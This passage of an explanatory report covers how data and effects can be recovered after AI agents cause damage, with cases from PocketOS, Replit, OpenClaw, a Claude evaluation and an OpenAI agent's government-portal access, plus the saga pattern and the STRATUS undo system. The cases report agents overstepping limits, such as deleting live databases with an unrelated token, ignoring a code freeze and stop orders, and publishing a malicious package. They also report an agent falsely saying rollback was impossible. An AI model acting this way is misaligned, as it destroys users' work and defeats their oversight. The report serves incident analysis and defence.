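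One commenter on Hacker News objected that plenty of humans have done the same thing, and put more blame on the lack of a separate test system. This is a good argument for isolating production, but the agent could still have run an easy check and didn't. Requiring Terraform's confirmation prompt wouldn't have guaranteed a check because, as otterley pointed out, an agent can answer the prompt itself.

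Grigorev is responsible for a setup in which one command could delete both the platform and its backups. The agent was mainly at fault for not checking the command's scope, because it had changed the state file and then presented `destroy` as a simpler way to continue the same cleanup. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself, but this would prevent the same failure only if he reads the deletion list each time. On 26 February he was confident enough in his knowledge of Terraform to let the command run without a deletion list, and in the interview he said he thinks he is still overconfident.

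## PocketOS and Replit: what could be restored after an agent deleted a database

Grigorev got his students' work back because AWS's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. Two months later Railway, a smaller cloud provider, also recovered a customer's data, but by then the customer had already restored a much older copy and his own customers had started working from it.

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database with a single request to Railway. Crane described the deletion on X about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover anything. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your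 database. Guardrails fix that*.

### One request from a staging task

The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software. Some login details there didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a Railway service keeps its data. To do so, it used an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The volume held the live database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

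Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for managing web domains could delete the database. Crane complains that Railway never warned him, and that every Railway token in effect has full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, including one that works only in a single project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and he concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped this deletion. But Crane needed a token limited to managing domains, and apart from a login system for third-party apps, none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation.

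### Two ways to delete the same volume

If someone had deleted the volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway would have asked for confirmation and then waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the customer could have cancelled during that time. When a program sent the delete command through Railway's API with its token, Railway carried it out at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had always relied on API deletions being immediate.

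The same deletion could therefore be undone if it was made by one route but, as far as a customer could tell, not if it was made by the other. The difference made some sense, because people click on the wrong thing, whereas a script normally runs only commands that somebody has written and tested. But an agent using the API can pick the wrong command as easily as a person can, and Railway's system handled its request like one from a tested script.

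Within days, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API now also get a 48-hour soft delete. If that rule had been in place on 24 April, Crane would have had until Sunday afternoon to cancel the deletion. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had more than enough time. But a customer who lost a volume on a Friday afternoon and didn't check until Monday would still be too late to cancel the deletion.

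### What Crane could see and what Railway had

Crane had volume backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. He quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He argued that a copy that disappears with the original shouldn't be called a backup. The newest copy he could access was three months old.

Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups", whether or not the customer has set up backups, in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. He says the old API command also deleted records that depended on the volume, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He doesn't specify whether these were the customer's backups, the offsite ones or both, or which ones Railway used for the rescue.

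Crane was right that the backups were missing from the dashboard, as the documentation had told him to expect. He was wrong to think that no backup less than three months old existed, but only Railway could have corrected him, and 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He suspected that Railway either knew the data was lost and was working out how to tell him, or had no way to recover it and was trying to invent one. The first guess was wrong, but the second may have been partly right, because a company with a rehearsed recovery procedure would probably have told him about it on the first day.

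On Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway confirmed it in an email to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). Railway's changelog, published after the recovery, still says the old API deletion had "no recovery path". That was true for customers, who couldn't restore the data themselves or know beforehand that Railway's staff could.

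### A restored database in a world that had moved on

On Saturday morning renters arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old copy so that the firms could operate. He then spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The restore took one system back three months and left every other system where it was. Rental firms that had joined PocketOS in those months no longer had an account in the database, but Stripe went on billing them. Crane expected that problem alone to take weeks to clean up. Some invented examples show the different ways in which an old copy can disagree with everything around it:

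| Before the deletion | Restored database | Outside systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rental firm joined a year ago | Account present | Stripe bills the firm | The two agree |
| A rental firm joined last month | No account | Stripe still bills the firm | The firm pays for an account that doesn't exist |
| A renter booked a car last week | No booking | Payment, calendar entry and email | Staff don't expect the renter but can rebuild the booking |
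| A renter booked in January and cancelled in April | Booking still active | Perhaps a refund and an email | Staff hold a car for nobody |
| An employee noted a dent in a car last week | No note | Nothing | Nobody can rebuild the note |

Crane reports missing accounts and bookings. He doesn't mention cancellations or internal notes, but any copy that old would get those wrong too. Staff who search for gaps will find a renter with a payment and no booking, but they have no particular reason to question a cancelled booking that the copy still shows as active.

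The payments, calendars and emails worked as an accidental backup, but an incomplete one. A payment record shows who paid and how much, but not necessarily for which car, and anything stored only in the database was missing. These records survived because other companies stored them in systems that a Railway token doesn't give access to.

Somebody also has to decide which system's records to trust. Stripe's *Real-time vs batch reconciliation* describes two ways of keeping a company's database consistent with its payment platform, one continuous and the other in periodic batches. A batch comparison could quickly list every firm that Stripe was billing and the restored database lacked. But a program that treated the database as correct might then have cancelled the subscriptions of all PocketOS's newest customers. A person had to know about the restore to see that Stripe's records were the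 better ones.

### Two databases on Monday

When Railway returned the data, PocketOS had two versions of its database. The recovered one presumably ended on Friday afternoon. The other contained the three-month-old copy, whatever Crane and his customers had rebuilt, and anything recorded since. Switching back to the recovered database would drop the weekend's new bookings. Combining the two would produce duplicates, because a booking for Saturday would appear once as the original and once as the version staff had pieced together from Stripe.

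Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Crane's announcement mentions only the recovery. Neither explains what happened to the records made between the deletion and the recovery, nor does the later interview in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. "All their data" may mean everything up to the deletion, since a backup made before then couldn't contain anything later. The weekend's records were probably few, and many would have had a matching payment or email.

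Restoring the old copy was a reasonable first step for Crane, who had renters at the counter and no answer from Railway, his provider. But it created a second version of the database that somebody later had to merge or abandon. If Railway had told him on Friday evening that it had a recent copy and needed the weekend to restore it, he could have asked the rental firms to keep new bookings in a separate list, which would have been much easier to add to the recovered database.

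### The customer whose volume was intact

After Abdelwahab's post, another Railway customer lost a database and asked for the same rescue. The customer, docrocket-mad, ran a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada. At 8:45 in the morning, a command deleted the business's bookings, customer details and financial records. Twenty minutes later, docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on Railway's help forum. Postgres is a database program that groups tables into *schemas*, and the command in the title deletes a schema and everything in it. The customer called the deletion accidental and did not mention an agent.

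In the answer that the forum pinned as the solution, the responder refused the request because Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands for customers who had made no backups. The responder explained that at PocketOS the agent had deleted the volume itself, an event in Railway's infrastructure for which Railway keeps a snapshot. In this case, the volume was working normally, and the customer had run a valid command inside the database.

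docrocket-mad accepted the distinction and closed the thread, but the reply didn't quite meet the request. The customer had asked for an earlier copy of the whole volume, and Abdelwahab had written that Railway keeps offsite backups for everybody. If those are dated copies, one from the previous day should still have contained the tables. If Railway keeps a mirror that it updates constantly, the deletion would have reached the mirror almost at once. Railway might also take its snapshot only when somebody deletes a volume, in which case it had nothing to offer here. The responder didn't explain which of these applies, so Railway may have been unable to help, or it may have had a usable copy and a policy against using it for mistakes of this kind.

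The customer, docrocket-mad, also misread the blog post, citing it as evidence that Railway had rescued PocketOS even though PocketOS had no backups configured. Abdelwahab doesn't write that, and Crane's complaint was that his backups had vanished. The thread ends with docrocket-mad working alone, trying to reconstruct the data from the *write-ahead log*, in which Postgres records each change. The customer had copied the database's files before restarting anything, which was a good choice because a failed repair couldn't then destroy the evidence.

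### Recovery by layer

A database holds rows of data and is stored on a volume, which is housed in a data centre. Damage can happen at any of these layers, and a safeguard for one may not protect another.

The smallest losses can be the hardest to repair, because the rest of the system still looks healthy. Another post on Railway's forum, *accidental data overwrite on Postgres* (2026), describes a small business that kept all its products, customers and orders in a single row. On 6 August a bug overwrote about 80 kilobytes of data in that row with mostly empty defaults. The row still existed, and its version counter had gone up by one as usual. The user understood that Railway's backups came only with a more expensive plan, and asked for a manual recovery.

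Rebuilding rows from related records may also recover little. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a user's software deleted credit ledger entries that it should have anonymized. Reconstructing the ledger from purchase records recovered one row. The user then added a database rule that blocks such deletions, but it protects only future entries.

It is easier to save the old value before each change. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends giving critical changes to an ordinary script that writes an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation. CJ Combs, a consultant also quoted there, set up something similar for a cleaning company whose agent might overwrite good records. A second agent collects new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can undo a mistake.

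The usual way to restore a whole database is *point-in-time recovery*. According to DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, a software company's description of its own product, this method starts a new database from a backup, then replays the logged changes up to a moment the user chooses. If docrocket-mad had had a backup from 2 a.m. and a complete log since then, replaying the log to 8:44 would have restored everything except changes made in the last minute before the deletion. Without the backup, there was no earlier copy to replay the log onto, and the customer depended on whatever changes the log still contained.

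Data on a volume can look lost when it isn't. In *PocketBase data lost after trial period ended*, a user paid to reactivate a suspended service and found it empty. According to Railway's automated reply, the service had come back on a new volume, and the old one, with about 50 megabytes of data, was still in storage and only needed reattaching. In *I dont see my data* (2026), Railway had taken a snapshot of a user's volume just before a security update and would keep it for 30 days. The user could see the snapshot but had to move to a more expensive plan to restore it.

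| Layer | Example of damage | What can repair it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | A bug overwrites one row with blanks | The old value, saved before the change | Works only if somebody set it up beforehand |
| Database | A command deletes a schema | A backup plus the log, replayed to just before the command | Leaves out valid changes made afterwards |
| Volume | An agent deletes PocketOS's volume | Cancelling a soft delete, or restoring a snapshot | Brings back any errors that the volume already contained |
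| Site | A provider loses a data centre | An offsite copy | The customer may not be able to see or use it |

A dated copy from a higher layer can repair damage lower down. Someone could fix the overwritten row by restoring the whole volume as it was that morning, but that would also erase everything the business had recorded since. It is better to restore the old volume separately and copy only the affected row into the current one. Soft delete doesn't help here because it only protects against deletion of the volume, and blanking rows doesn't delete the volume.

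Hearing that a provider "has backups" tells a customer little. It would have been more useful for the businesses above to know which layer the backups covered, how old the newest one was, and whether they could restore it themselves.

### Replit's false report that rollback would fail

In PocketOS's case, the provider couldn't tell the customer whether recovery was possible. Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent gave its user a wrong answer to the same question. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit, a platform on which people build programs by chatting with an agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, a count supplied by the agent.

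The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Fortune, he recovered the data himself and thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit's spokesman, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer, and that checkpoints, which are saved versions of the project, had reversed the deletion. Replit then changed the agent so that it searches the company's documentation before answering. Its chief executive also announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one can't delete the other.

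The agent was right about the deletion but wrong about what Replit had kept. An agent can read back the commands it has run, but it has to check the platform to find out whether a checkpoint exists and includes the database. Vanlightly recommends keeping recovery systems separate from the agent, because whatever caused the agent's error may also spoil its attempt at repair. Lemkin's recovery supports this advice, since the checkpoints worked regardless of what the agent had written about them.

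PocketOS's agent was also too pessimistic after the deletion. In the statement it wrote for Crane, it called deleting a database volume the most irreversible action possible, but three days later Railway had recovered the data. Before the deletion the agent had been too optimistic, since by its own account it guessed that the command would affect only staging.

If an agent wrongly treats an action as harmless before running it, the user can lose data. If it wrongly reports afterwards that nothing can be done, the user may give up while recovery is still possible, or build something new on top of recoverable data. It makes sense to take an agent's warning before an action seriously, but to doubt a later claim that the data is gone, at least until the provider has answered. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knows, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

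Replit's remedy helps when the documentation is complete. At PocketOS it would have produced a wrong answer backed by the documentation, because Railway's pages stated that the backups disappear with the volume and didn't lead Crane to the offsite copies. Agents and customers read the same pages. Only Railway's staff could check what was still in storage, and even they took more than a day.

There is even less reason to rely on an agent's explanation of why it acted. Crane published his agent's statement as a confession. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, interviewed him and asked whether the agent had written it in the original session or in a new one, where it would only have been interpreting what it was shown. The company advises people to ask for session logs. That is good advice for recovery, despite the company's commercial interest, because the exact command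 and the volume's identifier, both of which Crane had, are more useful to a support engineer than the agent's statement.

### A lost television season

In October 2026, a few weeks before the premiere on 22 November, the finished edit of the Swedish reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared from a server belonging to the production company Mastiff. The production lost months of work and had no working backup, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season to 2027. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

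The agent's role is uncertain. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, at first knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own. At about 3 p.m. TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interprets Lindqvist's comments as not ruling AI out. Her denial would be consistent with an employee giving an agent a bad instruction, but TV4's later statement is hard to reconcile with that. TV4 has not published its investigation, and Mastiff's chief executive referred questions back to TV4.

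Nobody disputes that the edit is gone or that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the only option left is for Mastiff's editors to edit the season again and repeat every decision they made. The footage is like Grigorev's Terraform configuration, which let him rebuild his servers but not recover his students' answers. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are lost and that several hundred people will have to help replace them.

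Tom's Hardware suggests that snapshots, old file versions or disk forensics might still recover something. TV4 has given no sign that it expects to recover anything. It also hasn't explained how the backup failed, but a nightly restore test like Grigorev's would probably have exposed the fault while the edit still existed.

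## Sent messages, published packages and opened files: effects that cannot be called back

Mastiff's edit and PocketOS's database disappeared from computers that the companies or their suppliers ran, so a recent copy would have restored them. A backup doesn't help once a message, a payment or a program has reached somebody else, because the sender usually can't remove it there. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a customer's own "four walls" are harder to undo. His warning is more credible because he has a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

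Some services let users undo an action for a short time. The limits below have been stable for several years, though providers can change them.

| Action | Time to take it back | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email from Gmail's website | 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings | The recipient's copy, once the email has left |
| Sending an iMessage | 2 minutes | Whatever the recipient has already read or saved |
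| Moving an email to Gmail's trash | 30 days | Nothing, because the trash is in the user's own account |
| Publishing a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software | 72 hours if no other npm package depends on it, with stricter conditions later | Copies on other people's computers |
| Paying through ACH, the US network for routine bank payments | 5 banking days after settlement, and only for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount | Money the recipient has withdrawn |
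| Sending money abroad as a US consumer | 30 minutes, unless the recipient has already received it | Money the recipient has received |
| Sending a wire through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments | None once the receiving bank has its credit | The whole payment |

### Messages

An "undo send" button cancels an email that the program holds for a few seconds after the user clicks send. It can't retrieve an email that has already left. The delay helps a person who notices the wrong name just after clicking, but it is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends through Gmail's API doesn't get one unless its developer builds it. Railway's API also lacked a delay when PocketOS lost its database.

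Recalling a delivered message requires control of the recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's Outlook can delete a sent email from a colleague's mailbox because one organisation runs both accounts, but it can't delete one from a customer's Gmail account. Apple runs both ends of iMessage, so it can offer recall, though a recipient with an old version of Apple's software may still see the original.

iMessage's two-minute limit for unsending a message leaves little time to undo a mass mailing. In late January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts through its user's accounts. He had it send him a daily news digest, then gave it access to iMessage. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages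 and also spammed random contacts. If 500 messages had gone out at once and Boyd had needed five seconds to withdraw each one by hand, he could have withdrawn only 24 before the two minutes ran out.

Boyd could explain the messages to his wife in person, but the random contacts had to work out for themselves whether someone had stolen his account. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the tool was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. That is a fair answer to Boyd, because he chose to install the tool, but not to his contacts.

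### Stopping an agent and getting the mail back

PC Gamer (2026) reported that on 23 February Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, described watching an OpenClaw agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox. According to PoweredByAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), she had asked it to look through the inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and confirm before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The account is based on Yue's own post and screenshots.

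Yue told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* adds that she had tested it on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough that she trusted it. She thinks the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which an agent shortens the record of a long session to make room for more and can lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting".

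Her phone was a poor emergency stop because it could only send the agent more instructions, and the agent was already ignoring one. At the computer, a user can close the program even if the agent doesn't respond, but getting there takes time. If an agent deletes five emails a second (an invented rate), it will delete 300 during a one-minute dash across the house.

Closing the program doesn't restore the deleted mail, though. Whether a user in Yue's position can recover it depends on how the agent deleted it. If the agent moved the messages to a trash folder like Gmail's, she has weeks to move them back, and the main difficulty is separating the agent's deletions from her own. Sorting by time of deletion would help, if the agent's log records it. If the agent erased the messages permanently, a user with a personal Gmail account can do little herself, but the administrator of a company account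 can restore them for another 25 days. Senders may also still have their copies.

This makes the two OpenClaw cases very different to recover from. An agent that spends an extra minute filling a trash folder leaves more to tidy up, while one that spends it sending messages reaches more people, and the sender can withdraw each message only for a short time.

### Packages that other people have installed

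Programmers share software as *packages*, which others download and install from public registries. Removing a package from its registry prevents new downloads but doesn't uninstall existing copies. PyPI, the Python registry, also lets a publisher *yank* a release, which makes installers skip it unless someone asks for that exact version.

Package registries restrict removal because deleting a package can also do damage. In March 2016 a developer took down *left-pad*, an npm package only a few lines long, and software projects that depended on it stopped building until npm restored it.

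In July 2026, a misconfigured security test gave a Claude model internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

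Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of a newsletter on technology reporting, checked PyPI's public records. They show that the package appeared on 18 July, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, and that Python's standard installer downloaded it 19 times that day. The two accounts may differ because one system can download a package twice and a quarantine can come before full removal. By either account, the automatic removal was fast but came too late for those 15 systems.

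Anthropic first learned of the incident on 24 July, while reviewing its test records. On 27 July, nine days after publication, it tried to notify the three organisations affected by this and two other incidents found in the same review. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had notified all affected parties.

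During the cleanup, Anthropic gave PyPI's team technical details to help it recognise the package, and worked with the organisations it had reached to repair their systems. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the package had copied that company's credentials. Deleting every copy of the package would still have left those credentials exposed, so a full repair meant replacing them and checking what anyone had done with them since 18 July. Finding the owners of affected machines is also hard, because a public download count doesn't show whose computers the package went to.

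A publisher can also accidentally release something that other people want to keep. In late March, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026), a routine update put the full source code of Claude Code into a public package, and developers copied roughly 512,000 lines of it within hours. npm lets publishers remove a package without extra conditions for 72 hours, but removal may stop being useful much sooner.

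### Refunds and final payments

To refund card charges, a merchant needs a reliable list of whom it charged. PocketOS's restored database could not provide one for the newer firms that Stripe was still billing. US law also lets cardholders dispute a billing error themselves within 60 days after the statement that shows it.

Bank transfers give the sender much less control. An ACH reversal is a request to the receiving bank to take the money back, and it may fail if the account is empty. To recover a Fedwire payment, the sender has to persuade the recipient to return it, or sue. If an agent pays a genuine supplier twice, the supplier will probably credit the next invoice to keep the customer, but money paid to a fraudster is probably lost. The payment system treats both transfers alike, so whether the mistake can be compensated for depends largely on who received the money.

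If a merchant refunds a charge while the customer's bank is also processing a dispute, the customer may get the money twice, and the merchant then has to recover the second payment. Checking for open disputes before telling an agent to refund everybody can help avoid this.

### Leaked keys and leaked histories

A company can't delete a stranger's copy of a leaked password or API key, but it can make the copy useless by creating a new key, switching its programs to it and cancelling the old one. Cancelling the old key first stops any misuse at once but breaks every program that still uses it. Cancelling it last keeps everything running but gives a thief more time. If someone may already be using the key, a short outage is usually the better choice. Either way, the company must check what happened while the old key worked, because a new key doesn't reverse purchases, deletions or downloads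 made with the old one.

Exposed personal data can at best be partly replaced. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches, such as those at Origin, Optus and Medibank. Origin, an energy supplier, exposed card and bank details of around 900,000 customers, and a bank can issue new card numbers. Optus, a mobile operator, exposed customers' passport and driving licence numbers, which governments can replace with some effort, and their home addresses, which customers can change only by moving. Medibank, a health insurer, exposed health claims data of around 9.7 million people, and a medical history cannot be replaced.

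An apology, compensation or free credit monitoring may reduce the harm, but none of them makes the information private again.

### What a late notice takes away

The owner of an affected system can't replace a key or close a gap that it doesn't know about. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives the dates that followed:

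| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem | 88 |

OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that there was no notification until 10 September. Both OpenAI and the government failed to detect the access for 54 days, which was a failure of monitoring on both sides. The further 29-day delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already had a record of the incident.

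Those 29 days could matter a great deal. If an agency keeps detailed access logs for 60 days and the notice arrives on day 54, its investigators can still read the entries from the day of the access. By day 83 those entries are gone, and the investigators have to rely on whatever the outside company kept. The delay also leaves the weakness open to anyone else who finds it and postpones any warning the agency has to give the public. Legal deadlines don't necessarily prevent this. The EU's data protection regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach, but the clock starts only when the organisation becomes aware of it, so a late tip from outside delays the deadline too.

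I think a short early notice marked as preliminary is better in nearly every case than a later one that has been fully checked. A hasty notice can be wrong. Anthropic notified people three days after it identified its incidents, and its quick search had missed a fourth, from January, which it found only in August. But Anthropic could correct an incomplete account by publishing a fuller one, whereas an agency notified late can't recover a log it has already erased. This assumes that somebody at the other end reads the notice. OpenAI's email waited about 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

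### When a correction makes things worse

A correction helps when people would otherwise act on something false and still have time to change their plans. If a shop's agent emails the wrong collection time, a second email saves customers a wasted trip.

A retraction should go only to the people who received the mistaken message. In the price-plan example, the agent had emailed 400 of 1,000 customers when it stopped. If the company sends a retraction to all 1,000, 600 people will first hear about the price change in a message cancelling it, and some of them will write in to ask what it means. The company also needs to decide whether to keep the new price before it writes to anyone. If it retracts the price on Monday and reinstates it on Wednesday, the 400 customers will have received three contradictory emails and will have little reason to believe the last one.

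When an agent sends spam, as Boyd's did, the first step is to cut off its access to the messaging account. The owner can then write one short message by hand to tell worried contacts that nobody has stolen the account. An apology sent by the same agent could set off more spam. If a stray message was plainly meaningless, a follow-up may bother people more than silence would.

Corrections can also disclose more than the original error did. Suppose a clinic's agent emails a patient's test result to the wrong address. A follow-up that names the patient and the test repeats the disclosure, perhaps to someone who never opened the first email. The clinic can instead ask the recipient to delete "the message sent at 10:42" without describing it. If the agent made the same mistake with 50 addresses, an apology that lists them all in the "To" line reveals each recipient's address to the others. The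 patient needs a separate, more detailed message, because she can only protect herself if she knows what leaked.

Attempts to remove leaked material can harm people who did nothing wrong. Built In lists both the leaked source code and "a massive copyright takedown error" among Anthropic's incidents that spring. A takedown request asks a website to remove somebody else's files, so one that is too broad can take down unrelated files while copies of the leaked material may survive elsewhere. Before sending a bulk request, a person should open a sample of the listed files and check that they contain the leaked material.

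## STRATUS and RAC: reversing an agent's steps after a failure

Grigorev and Crane had to work out for themselves what an agent had changed and how to fix it. Software can do part of that work if it records the agent's steps and has a way to reverse or offset each one. STRATUS (2025) does this for agents that repair cloud systems, and Robust Agent Compensation, or RAC (2026), does it for agents that book, order or schedule things through software tools. Both borrow from database research of the 1980s.

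### The saga

A database transaction makes other programs wait for the data it is changing. The wait is harmless if the transaction takes milliseconds, but not if it takes hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a *saga*. Each step *commits* before the next one starts, making its changes permanent and available to other programs. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating actions repair the partial execution.

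Suppose a task has steps T1, T2 and T3, and C1 and C2 are the compensating actions for the first two. If T3 fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a glossary entry by the software company Tacnode, explains that compensating actions run in reverse order. The order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. In the price-plan task, the amount of each charge comes from the customer's record. If a rollback restored the old price before looking up how much to refund, it would refund the wrong amount.

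If the company runs the whole price-plan task as one saga and the charge to customer 251 fails, the saga performs the full rollback of 1,250 actions. This still leaves 250 customers with a charge and a refund on their statements and 400 with contradictory emails. Because the saga works in strict reverse order, it also sends each correction email before it restores the customer's record. If restoring the record then fails, the company has told the customer something untrue, so it may be better to hold the correction emails until the end of the rollback.

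The company could instead run 1,000 three-step sagas, one for each customer. Then a failed charge to customer 251 requires only two compensating actions, one email and one record, and the first 250 customers keep their new plan.

Sagas began mainly as a way to speed up single databases, according to *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, a programmer's article about booking trips through several services. They are now also used for tasks that cross several systems. Agents make this harder because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write the whole sequence and its reversal in advance.

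### How STRATUS limits the damage of a failed repair

Engineers often repair a cloud service by trying something and watching what happens, and a wrong attempt can make an outage worse, as it did at Knight Capital. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets language models make these attempts without a human. One agent detects faults, another diagnoses them, a third tries to repair them and a fourth undoes failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A fixed program decides which agent runs next.

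The system's safety rule, *Transactional No-Regression*, depends on a score for how bad the system's condition is:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

Here *s* is the state of the system, |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time) and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive. For example, if the weights were 1, 5 and 10, a system with five alerts, two broken commitments and no unhealthy machines would score 15. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

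Each repair attempt contains at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before the attempt (*s*pre), runs the commands, and measures the state afterwards (*s*post). It keeps the changes if the system hasn't crashed and μ(*s*post) ≤ μ(*s*pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores *s*pre.

The guarantee holds because reading the system changes nothing, an attempt that STRATUS keeps ends with a score no higher than it started with, and an attempt that it undoes ends with the score it started with. If the fault starts with a score of *b*, the score after every attempt is therefore at most *b*. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly.

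The rule allows the score to rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade takes the score from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, and STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, an upgrade to a faulty version of a program takes the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS undoes it, returning the score to 15. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values hidden because the other agents don't see them. But the faulty upgrade begins by reducing the number of running copies of the program to zero, so users could lose the service until the undo finishes.

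To undo an attempt, STRATUS keeps a *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Each entry holds a command and a recorded state of the object the command affects. If the agent changes the same program's settings twice, the undo agent first restores the settings from between the two changes and then the original ones. The opposite order would leave the program with the intermediate settings.

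Cloud systems suit this method unusually well. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, an engineer declares the state they want, such as three copies of version 5, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system until it matches. To undo a change, the agent can often just resubmit the earlier declaration. STRATUS also rejects any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

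### What undoing added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs small cloud systems and breaks them on purpose. It includes 13 problems that an agent has to repair. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of them and the best competing agent repaired six. Three problems are a small margin, but the team also ran STRATUS with parts of it switched off:

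| Version (all with GPT-4o) | Problems repaired, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Best competing agent | 6 | 223 seconds | $0.21 |

Retrying without undoing repaired only one more problem than making a single attempt. Retrying with undoing repaired six more than that, probably because a failed repair leaves extra damage that makes the next attempt harder. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems. A stronger model would probably need fewer retries, so undoing would matter less often.

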